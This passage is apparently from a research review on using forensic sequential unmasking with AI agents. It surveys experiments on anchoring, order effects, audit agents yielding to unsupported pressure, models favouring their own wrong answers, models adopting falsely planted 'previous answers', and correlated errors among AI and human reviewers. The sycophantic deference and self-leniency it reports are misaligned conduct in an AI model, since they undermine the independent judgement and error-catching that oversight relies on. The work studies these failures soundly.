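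But when the models scored the résumés one at a time, the applicant's background barely mattered, shifting the score by less than 0.13 points out of 100. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' result, but the two studies used different models, countries and cues. Most of Chen and Xiao's models also recommended every applicant for the shortlist, so those recommendations could reveal little discrimination. The safest reading is that a leak makes bias possible but doesn't show that it exists, so an operator has to test for the leak and the bias separately.

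An operator can easily test whether a masked file still reveals the client by giving it to a fresh session, listing five possible clients and asking which one it is. If the model is right much more than 20% of the time over many files, the masking is failing, and the model's stated reasons may help to find the clues. Wrong guesses are weaker evidence that the masking works, because a clue might influence a verdict without being strong enough to identify the client.

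A summary can also leak hidden information through its word choice, which is harder to notice. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had AI models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, giving them a different name each time. They then removed the names and made gendered job titles neutral. A simple statistical program could still reliably tell whether the model had seen a man's or a woman's name, because the name had affected which neutral words the model chose. The résumés showed much weaker traces of whether the name was German or Turkish.

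If an AI model acting as the case manager reads the client's name and then writes an anonymous summary for the investigative agent, the name may already have influenced the summary, and removing the name afterwards will not undo that influence. It is safer to use a separate tool to remove the name from the original documents first, then have a fresh session write the summary from the masked version.

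## Experiments on the order in which AI agents see information

Sequential unmasking can improve an examiner's final finding only if the order of information affects the examiner's judgment and the examiner sticks to the judgment recorded first after seeing the biasing information. Experiments on AI models provide evidence that order matters in some settings. Whether a model sticks to its first judgment depends heavily on the model and on who disagrees with it.

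### A misleading document at the top of the page

Xiao and Yu ran the most direct test of order in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026). They generated 1,000 small collections of fictional documents, so that no model could know the answers from training, and gave ten models a search tool. One question was who directed the "Stellenbrook Symposium" in 2003. Three documents named the right person, two named someone else, and 15 were irrelevant. The first page of search results always showed one document for each candidate and one irrelevant document, and only the order of the two candidates' documents changed.

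Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models give the wrong name more often. The increase ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with 26 for Claude Opus 5 and 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the effect of document order on it is uncertain.

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, so they didn't have to search. Order then had no detectable effect on nine models, but it raised wrong answers by 7.5 points in the tenth, Qwen3-Next.

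Searching alone may not explain the bias, because the searching agents had only three tool calls. An agent that searched once could open two documents, usually one for each candidate, while the full set showed a majority of three to two. An agent facing a tie has little to go on except order. Declining to answer may be sensible in that case, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its runs, which partly explains its small effect. Still, real investigators also work with limited time and partial evidence, so the searching condition is probably closer to an audit.

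Order also affected the models differently. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong name in the 58 runs where it also opened the document naming the right person. It gave the wrong name in 43% of the 142 runs where it didn't open that document, so an operator could probably protect Opus 5 by making it read both. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always opened the correct document but still gave the wrong name 69% of the time.

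### Answering too early

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested how the order of findings affects medical diagnosis. They showed nine models the findings from 1,050 published cases one at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, the model either waited or made a final choice among ten diagnoses. Shuffling the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

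Much of this probably happened because the models answered too soon. If a model stops after five findings, shuffling the first twenty changes which five it sees. When models waited until they had seen the same set of findings in both orders, they gave the ten diagnoses similar probabilities, although their final outcomes still often differed. This roughly agrees with Xiao and Yu's result for complete evidence. But *Elicitation Matters* (2026) found that a language model's estimates depended on the order of a few observations even when the final set was identical. A standard statistical method, used for comparison, gave the same final result regardless of order.

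With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered before the evidence was sufficient in 97% of cases, compared with 25% with it off, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 71% to 29%. When Feng and colleagues blocked all answers until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 30 to 48 points on the cases that models had originally answered too early. An operator can't copy this exactly, because knowing when the evidence is sufficient requires knowing the right diagnosis. But if a protocol like Chhabra's requires a hypothesis after the first batch of files, the agent should at least be able to record that it doesn't know yet.

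### A wrong suggestion at the start

In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu added a user's guess to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the agent to check. Three documents supported the right answer and three the wrong one, but those supporting the right answer were firsthand records from the time. The agents had eight tool calls, enough to find and read documents on both sides.

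A wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six models. It had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Fable 5 was again excluded because too many of its responses were missing. A correct guess generally improved accuracy, by up to 31 points, so following the advice to withhold guesses can lower accuracy when the person guessing is usually right.

Xiao and Yu could see where each investigation went wrong:

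- The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the opposing evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna put the suggested name in 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when nobody had suggested it. The search tool matched keywords, so it returned documents about that person. Luna's share of runs that turned up any opposing document fell from 76% to about 21%.
- Qwen3-Next usually found opposing documents but often left them unopened.
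- Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 opened the opposing documents nearly as often as before and were still wrong more often. MiniMax gave the suggested wrong answer in 45% of the runs where it had opened one.

The researchers then told six of the models to search explicitly for evidence against their leading hypothesis. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Change in accuracy from the instruction | Change in how often it opened opposing evidence |
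|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +34.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +39.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +22.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | +7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | none detected | −1.0 | +0.5 |

The instruction worked well on models that had not been looking at the opposing evidence. GLM-5 also improved, but it had already been opening that evidence almost every time it appeared, so its improvement must have come from how it used the documents. With the instruction, MiniMax read more but became less accurate. Telling it to open a source for each candidate also lowered its accuracy, by 12.5 points. These tests were exploratory, but they show that an operator can't judge an agent's fairness by counting the opposing documents it opened.

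Other experiments also found that agents see contrary evidence without using it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments to find the underlying fault in an organism. In 91% of sessions they ran at least one experiment whose result could separate the true fault from an alternative, but they reached the right diagnosis in 30% of those sessions. They typically ran 16 more experiments after the first informative one, so they had time to reconsider. In *DERELAB* (2026), several models correctly labeled a new fact as weakening a conclusion but said in the same reply that the conclusion still followed.

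A forensic case manager would withhold the guess. If the agent must have it, results from the better models in Xiao and Yu's experiment suggest that a capable agent can check an uncertain guess fairly. However, the guess in that experiment was openly tentative. A false expert note that expressed no such doubt led Opus 4.7 to reverse many of its correct verdicts.

Investigators can also bias themselves by naming a culprit early, as Barbara O'Brien found with people who read a police file. Xiao and Yu had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, which reliably changed accuracy in only one model, GLM-5, which improved by 9.5 points. This result is mildly reassuring, but the agents had no reason to believe their guesses, because the names were fictional and the agents had read nothing yet. O'Brien's participants had some evidence against someone, though it was weak.

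### Inheriting a dead end

Long investigations often pass from one agent session to another, along with a record of the work so far. Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten steps along a trail that led nowhere, then measured how often the agents switched to the productive trail. For comparison, other agents received an equally long record of irrelevant searches.

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of runs with no record, 87% with the irrelevant record and 23.5% with the dead-end record. Seven other models switched less often with the dead-end record than with the irrelevant one, by 4 to 17 points, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the work in the notes as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. An operator who wants a fresh look should therefore leave out the old search history, since labeling it as someone else's work probably won't help.

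### Knowing how things turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. An incident reviewer who knows that a software update caused a crash may be too harsh on the engineer who approved it. The bias is well established in people.

The recent models in Jhang's experiment slightly overcorrected on average when told to ignore a known outcome. Jhang also tested whether it would help to ask for five weighted estimates and average them. With Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting, this raised the after-the-fact estimates by more than four points relative to the estimates made in advance, in the direction of hindsight bias. It made gpt-oss-120b worse at the simpler task of saying how likely an event was after reading that it had happened. The model's answers were about ten points further from 100% with five estimates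 than with one.

The situations in this experiment came from a public dataset, so the training data may have included some of the outcomes. If so, the models' advance estimates were not truly blind, and the experiment would understate hindsight bias.

An operator can borrow from sequential unmasking instead of asking a reviewer to forget the crash. The operator gives a fresh session only the records that existed when the engineer approved the update, asks how risky the update looked, and logs the answer before any session learns about the crash. This fails if the incident is famous enough for the model to know about it. *HindsightBench* (2026) measures this kind of leak by giving models dated decisions, such as proposing trades in September 2008, and checking whether they draw on later events. A full test of a mid-priced commercial model cost $19 to $30, which is cheap enough to run before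 an important review. But the main score can change when the same model runs at a different numerical precision, so an operator should test the exact version that will do the review.

### Holding on to a first answer

An ideal agent would revise a recorded judgment in proportion to new evidence. The models tested in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) revised their judgments too little in some cases and too much in others.

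The researchers mostly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. It chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then was shown an answer attributed to another model, along with that model's accuracy. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in some runs and hid it in others. Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when the first answer was visible and 33% when it was hidden. When the other model's answer contradicted Gemma's, the figures were 39% and 85%.

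Seeing the answer made the model more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information. The model wasn't simply copying, since it usually corrected an obviously wrong answer planted by the researchers. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see.

When the first answer was hidden, Gemma gave far too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, if the two are independent, the probability that the first answer is right becomes

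(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%.

The model should keep its answer, but Gemma switched more than half the time unless it had been at least 96% sure. It often switched even when the adviser was no more accurate than chance. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount.

If agents behave like this, leaving the blind judgment in view will help the agent stick to it under later pressure, as sequential unmasking requires, but will do so even when the judgment was wrong. An operator who wants a real reconsideration should hide the first answer or present it as another reviewer's, though the agent may then give in too easily to whoever disagrees.

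All of these models are old, and newer ones seem less attached to their supposed past. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas and falsely told each one that it had earlier chosen a position it did not prefer. Three older models then favored the planted position over their real preference in 80% to 100% of cases. The other five did so in 12% to 42%, and GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate. The word "your" in "your previous answer" accounted for most of the effect. After reading an argument for their original preference, seven of the eight models still favored the planted position in 26% to 47% of the cases where they had adopted it. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so these results may overstate how firmly a model would defend a false figure in an audit. They are still a reason to store an agent's first judgment where nobody can alter it, because a forged entry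 could influence the agent as well as mislead a reader.

A model can repeat an answer without being committed to it. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) asked models for an immediate answer and separately had them reason through the same question. When the immediate answer was wrong, the reasoned answer repeated the error in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and the test. A tendency to make the same mistake on the same question is enough to explain these repeated errors.

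### AI auditors and unsupported disagreement

Wang's audit experiment is the closest test of whether a professional judgment holds. It covers 12 combinations of model and reasoning level, from four model families. Each played a senior associate reviewing a manufacturer's reserves for bad debts, obsolete stock and warranty claims. In one case, management had set aside $850,000 for bad debts, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. A larger reserve lowers reported profit, so the audit team's estimate is more cautious.

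The agent first gave its own estimate, which Wang placed on a scale where 0 is management's figure and 100 is the midpoint of the team's expectation. When the agent had only management's explanation, the average estimate in each setting was between 83 and 100. Adding three supporting documents moved the average toward management's figure by 9 to 70 points in every setting, so the models did change their estimates in response to evidence.

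Someone then told the agent that its estimate was too high or too low, gave no reason, and asked it to reconsider. The experiment had 9,050 follow-ups, including neutral requests to confirm the estimate. The table gives the average change for six settings. In each cell, the first number is the change after "too high", which favors the client, and the second is the change after "too low".

| Model | Engagement partner | Peer | Outside reviewer | Client's finance chief |
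|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 / +8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol, low effort | 0 / +14 | 0 / +11 | 0 / +12 | 0 / +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4 / +10 | −4 / +5 | −1 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −20 / +30 | −1 / 0 | −2 / +3 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −32 / +30 | −14 / +13 | −20 / +17 | −12 / +4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | −59 / +77 | −18 / +50 | −57 / +59 | +3 / +71 |

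The engagement partner, who leads the audit, shifted the average significantly more than a neutral request did in nine of the 12 settings. A fellow associate and an outside reviewer each did so in seven. But when the client's finance chief said the estimate was too high, the GPT-6 models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it. Haiku 5.5 lowered it in about a third of runs and Qwen3.8 in about a quarter.

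The outside reviewer moved the agents' estimates at least as much as a colleague did. Wang had expected the reviewer to have as little influence as the client, because neither belongs to the audit firm. The agents apparently resist people with a stake in the result rather than all outsiders.

The GPT-6 models and Opus 5.5 moved almost only toward caution, while Sonnet, Haiku, Gemma and Qwen with reasoning yielded in both directions. Model size and reasoning effort didn't explain the difference. The cautious models mostly moved back to the team's expectation. Many of their estimates had been lower because the agent had accepted the client's documents, so it in effect gave up a conclusion based on evidence because someone disagreed. If a firm's reviewers only ever asked whether a reserve was too low, they would push these models toward unnecessary adjustments and extra work.

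The experiment can't show whether the changes made the estimates less accurate, because the cases have no correct answer. It can also be reasonable for a junior auditor to look again when the partner objects, since reviewing the work is the partner's job.

### Offers of promotion and jobs

In some runs, the partner added that the agent was the front runner for promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening and praised the agent's work. Neither hint made the agents yield more in any setting. Compared with an equally long but irrelevant message, the hints reduced the agents' movement toward the challenger's position by about 6 points on the 100-point scale. They also made the agents 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and 59 points more likely to name a threat to independence.

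Part of the reduction in movement may be due to flattery. An early version of the comparison message, which said the partner had found the working papers in good order, also reduced movement. Compared with that message, the hints reduced movement significantly in only four settings. The escalations are harder to attribute to flattery.

The agents treated the two offers differently. Opus 5.5 always called the client's hint of a job a threat to independence, but never said this of the partner's hint of a promotion. This matches the profession's ethics code, which lists employment with a client as a threat but not promotion within the firm. It also suggests that the model recognizes the conflicts of interest that auditors write about, but may miss a conflict they haven't written about.

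### Comparison with human auditors

Most of the AI models reacted to peers and clients in the opposite way from the human auditors in the studies that Wang reviews. In a 2001 experiment by Lord and DeZoort, auditors were more willing to approve a seriously misstated balance if a superior told them to, but pressure from peers had no significant effect. In other experiments, client pressure led auditors to propose smaller corrections, although heavy pressure made some propose larger ones. Like the auditors, the models deferred to a superior, but the GPT-6 models and Opus did so almost only when the superior wanted more caution.

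This comparison is rough because Wang didn't test people on the same cases, the older studies rarely varied the direction of the pressure, and "peer pressure" in the 2001 experiment meant what colleagues considered normal, not an explicit objection. The evidence that career inducements corrupt judgment is also mixed. A 2024 study found that career concerns made human auditors more conservative about important clients.

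### What a logged first estimate exposes

The agents in Wang's experiment had their first estimates in front of them when the challenge arrived, and many changed them anyway. Recording a judgment did not make it hold. (Wang never hid the first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether seeing it helped.)

Agents that gave way to a partner's objection usually worked out a new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the partner. If the file contained only the final estimate and its explanation, the estimate would look like an independent judgment that happened to agree with the partner. Including the first estimate and the partner's message shows that the agent changed its figure after receiving an opinion but no new evidence. Wang therefore recommends logging every challenge.

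An operator also needs to know how often an agent changes its estimate when nobody objects. Sonnet 5.5 changed its estimate in 8% of runs after a neutral request to confirm it and in 100% after the partner said "too low", so a change in Sonnet's log is good evidence of deference. Qwen3.8 without reasoning changed its estimate in 40% of neutral runs, so a single change in its log is much weaker evidence.

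The log is hardest to interpret when an opinion and new evidence arrive together. If the partner sends a contract and says it proves the reserve is too low, nobody can tell whether the contract or the partner's opinion changed the agent's estimate. The operator could give the agent the contract first, log a second estimate, and then reveal the partner's view.

Limits on revision might prevent some of these shifts. Wang proposes telling the agent to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but has not tested this. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes a stricter rule for a troubleshooting agent, which keeps its diagnosis unless it can cite evidence from the conversation and a separate verification step supports the change. This rule resembles the forensic limits on changing a confident first reading, and has the same drawback of making confident mistakes harder to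 correct.

The log may also start too late to capture the biasing file's effect on the agent's judgment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes agents that settle on one interpretation early and follow it for the rest of the run. If the agent reads the biasing file before it writes its first estimate, the log will show a stable judgment that was biased from the start.

When an agent's first and final judgments differ, the agent is poorly suited to choose between them. Shen and Yao gave the small model Qwen3-8B two of its own conflicting answers, one from partway through its reasoning and one from the end, without saying which was which. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer in 7% of cases on one test and never on the other.

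## Experiments with a second AI reviewer

In a blind second examination, a forensic laboratory has a different examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first conclusion. An operator of AI agents can separately vary whether the second reviewer has the conversation in which the first one worked, knows the first one's conclusion, or has the same training. A fresh session of the same model lacks the conversation but has the same training. Another company's model has different training, but it knows the conclusion if it reads the first report. Hiding the conclusion made human firearms examiners disagree far more often, but that result doesn't show whether the conversation or the training also matters.

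### A fresh session of the same model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short works in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted 150 errors, five in each work, such as a wrong fact or an internal contradiction. Song compared ten ways of reviewing these works over 900 sessions, 90 for each.

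The main score, called F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found (recall) with the share of its findings that were planted errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer gets a high F1 only if it finds many errors and raises few false alarms.

Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed its work in the same conversation where it wrote the work. A fresh session that saw only the finished work scored 28.6%, a difference well within the range of chance. The fresh session also lacked the user's original request, so even a larger gap would not have shown that the old conversation caused the lower score.

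When Song asked Claude to review its work a second time in the same conversation, Claude scored 21.7%, significantly worse than in the fresh session. Song concludes that a second look helps only in a fresh session, but the low score may have a simpler explanation. Song asked Claude to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before and scored the second pass separately, so Claude lost credit for any error it found the first time and did not repeat. Counting the errors found in both passes is fairer. In the first run, the two passes together found 53 of the 150 errors, while two fresh sessions together found 64. Song did not test whether that difference was due to chance.

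*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) also has problems with its records. It first reported that a fresh session clearly beat self-review in all three runs, but Song withdrew this claim in a corrected version. The fresh session scored higher than self-review in the first run (37.2% to 25.7%) and lower in the second (25.0% to 28.6%). Song excluded the third self-review run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so nobody can confirm that the model produced them. That run had a low score, and including it would make the fresh session's advantage statistically significant. The other records of Claude's reviews are also transcriptions without the raw output. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to other models, which the original scoring had counted as reviews that found nothing.

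Two findings give some reason to expect a larger benefit than Song found. In an experiment by Tsui that Song describes, 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the errors came from outside. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model. A fresh session that isn't told who did the work should avoid this bias.

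The second session's task may matter more than its fresh start. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a model can usefully check its own work if several earlier attempts have exposed disagreements and the checking session looks up or recalculates one disputed claim at a time. In an audit, if two runs disagree about whether a payment has a delivery note, a third session could search only for that note. This method would miss a mistake that both runs make, because they would not disagree about it.

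### Adding a different model

Song also counted how many planted errors at least one of two reviewers found. The table gives the results for the first run, in which GPT-5.4 saw only the finished work.

| The two reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude in the original conversation, twice | 53 of 150 (35%) |
| Two fresh sessions of Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude in the original conversation, and GPT-5.4 | 77 of 150 (51%) |
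| A fresh session of Claude, and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

Replacing the second Claude session with GPT-5.4 raised the combined share of errors found from 42.7% to 56.7%, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. But this doesn't show that different training was the reason, because GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. It found 64 errors on its own, as many as the two Claude sessions together. The three runs of fresh Claude sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second Claude review in this comparison found at most 37.

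Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are a better comparison for the mixed pair. On the 29 works where all the sessions succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference of four percentage points that could easily be due to chance. An operator might do as well by running the better model twice. A different model can also be a worse reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model Song tested, had an F1 score of 24.0%, lower than Claude's score when it reviewed its own work.

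To tell whether a second reviewer helps because it was trained differently from the model that wrote the work or because it is a more able reviewer, a researcher would need to have GPT-5.4 write some of the works too, and then have both models review everything. If different training is what helps, Claude should add more to the review of GPT-5.4's work than a second GPT-5.4 session does.

Some results suggest that the two models notice different errors. Two fresh Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either had found, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Claude's fresh session did better on code (an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%), and GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song didn't test these differences for significance, and the scoring may have favored GPT-5.4 because it relied partly on matching Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the first run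 were in English.

The totals in the table also leave out false alarms. Only about 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real defects that nobody planted. A different model can also add its own false alarms. Across sessions with other companies' models, 136 of 1,995 unmatched findings were complaints that some feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewing model had not learned about it. An audit reviewer with older training data might reject a genuine new accounting rule for the same reason.

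### When reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of the errors in a set of accounts. If their misses are independent, both miss

20% × 20% = 4%.

But suppose the second reviewer misses 60% of the errors that the first one missed. Then both miss

20% × 60% = 12%.

Three times as many errors get through as if the two reviewers' errors were independent, although each reviewer is just as accurate on its own. The second review is still worth having, since it cuts the misses from 20% to 12%, but an operator who assumes independence will expect it to cut them to 4%.

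Song's data show a milder version of this. In the first run, the fresh Claude session missed 94 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors, so it would have missed about 54 of those 94 if their misses were independent, but it missed 65.

Some errors are hard for every reviewer, which is enough to produce a correlation between the errors that two reviewers miss. Why both missed an error makes no difference to the company whose accounts are wrong, but it matters for the remedy. A different model can help if the cause is a blind spot from training, but not if the file lacks the necessary document.

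*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates a model's leniency toward its own errors from other reasons it might accept them. Models checked answers to questions about medical images, and the analysis covered only wrong answers. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how readily checkers in general accepted each model's errors. This is good evidence that a fresh session of the same model is a poor judge of that model's mistakes, at least on this task.

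Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models, Kim and others reported that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

This matters most for panels, in which several AI judges vote. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

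*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if the errors are perfectly correlated (*ρ* = 1). This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the panel will be.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of these, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong on 0.02%.

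Kohli's other results suggest that an operator gains little independence by mixing models from different companies. The average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Having all the models reason step by step raised the average to 0.46.

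Part of this may not be error, because Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected. But the same nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent judges on a task with definite answers, picking the better of two chatbot replies. Kohli also estimates that ten people would be equivalent to four to six independent judges. That estimate probably overstates people's independence, because Kohli simulated the ten by drawing at random from the pooled answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to err together.

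The result also holds for newer, more capable models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Although the three models came from different companies, together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

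Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But its accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of cases, about the safety of replies, the mixed panel beat those three by 71.3% to 68.0%. Weak models are independent partly because they make many errors that no other model makes, as a human checker who guesses would.

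Hossain and colleagues also warn against counting each vote as separate evidence. If ten judges vote on the same 100 cases, the sample size is 100, not 1,000. In up to 28% of their test comparisons, treating every vote as independent made one system look significantly better than another when a proper analysis found no significant difference.

An operator could choose reviewers by measuring shared errors directly. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured them for 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. For each pair of models, they estimated how often both would fail a question of a given difficulty if their errors were independent, and subtracted this from how often both did fail. They gave more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Judges tended to overrate models with which they shared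 more errors (a rank correlation of 0.51), and the pattern also appeared on mathematics problems not used in the measurement (0.44).

But the measure did little to improve a panel. Simple majority voting by three judges was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also penalizing shared errors raised it only to 88.2%. The panel had little independence to exploit, with only three judges and one much stronger than the others. Still, the result suggests that an operator should put a reviewer's accuracy ahead of its independence.

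### Showing the second reviewer the first answer

In many systems the second model reads the first one's answer before giving its own, which is non-blind verification. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests a common case, in which a judge rates revised work and the file still contains the previous version's score. The researchers replaced that score with a random number below the pass mark, without telling the judge, so it contained no information about the work. They also ran a condition in which the judge knew the work was a revision but saw no score, because knowing that the work had already failed might itself lower the rating. They conclude that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence.

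Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, asked which model makes the best second reviewer. Qwen2.5-72B answered multiple-choice questions that came with one of four misleading cues: that most people had chosen a certain wrong answer, that experts recommended it, that a colleague had made some irrelevant remark about it, or that the user believed it. An auditor model then received the question, the cue, and Qwen's reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The researchers also had each auditor answer alone, with the cue but without anything from Qwen. Averaging their results over the four cues gives these accuracies:

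| Auditor | Answering alone | After reading Qwen's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| GLM-5 | 77.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.0% | 62.0% |

Kimi resisted the cues best when it worked alone but was the worst auditor. The best auditor also depended on the cue. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three of the cues, but when the user had stated an opinion, it scored 64.0%, slightly below Qwen with no auditor (65.5%). GLM-5 scored 89.0% as auditor on those questions. Wang and colleagues therefore propose choosing an auditor for each kind of bias, using a small set of questions with known answers. Choosing auditors this way gave correct answers to 88.4% of separate test questions, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% for Qwen alone.

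To apply the rule, an operator has to know in advance which bias is present, and operators rarely do. In the table, Kimi alone scored 88.6%, about the same as the selection rule, although on a larger set of questions. An operator could apparently have done as well, and more easily, by giving the questions to Kimi and never showing it Qwen's answer, whatever the cue.

Deference to Qwen can't explain Kimi's fall from 88.6% to 60.5%. On the questions with a false majority opinion, Qwen alone was right 83% of the time and Kimi alone 87.5%. After reading Qwen's answer, Kimi was right 40% of the time, less than half what it would have scored by copying Qwen. The request to audit may have led Kimi to reject good answers, or the scoring program may have misread its replies. Until someone reads the transcripts to find out, the fall doesn't prove that seeing an earlier answer corrupts a reviewer.

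The first reviewer's reasoning can still be useful, because it may show that the model recognized the evidence and then followed the cue anyway. Under sequential unmasking, the second reviewer would see that reasoning only after recording its own answer. Wang and colleagues didn't test that order.

### People who check an AI's answer

The human staff who check an audit agent's findings usually see its conclusion first, so theirs is a non-blind check as well.

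In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well such checks work. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants rated how likely each answer was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually right but not always. It was right 75% of the time.

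Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. They seem to have treated confirmation of any part of its argument as support for its conclusion. In the second wave of the experiment, a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. After hours of paid checking, participants were right about 74% of the time, no more often than if they had accepted every answer unread.

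Half of the participants also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, and in the first wave those who had it did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help. An audit firm should probably not let an agent write the checklist for reviewing that agent's work.

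Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. We would expect the narrow spread among the 106 if most of them largely adopted GPT-4's answers, including its errors.

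The group had only ten people, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign them to it at random, so the experiment can't show how much of the false confidence came from seeing the answer first. Some questions may have been so hard, or the web pages about them so misleading, that people would have reached the same wrong answer unaided. GPT-4 is also an old model, and people may find it harder to spot a better model's errors.

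An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older chatbot, and their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the chatbot's own 75%. Half of them had first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were right more often than the other half when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

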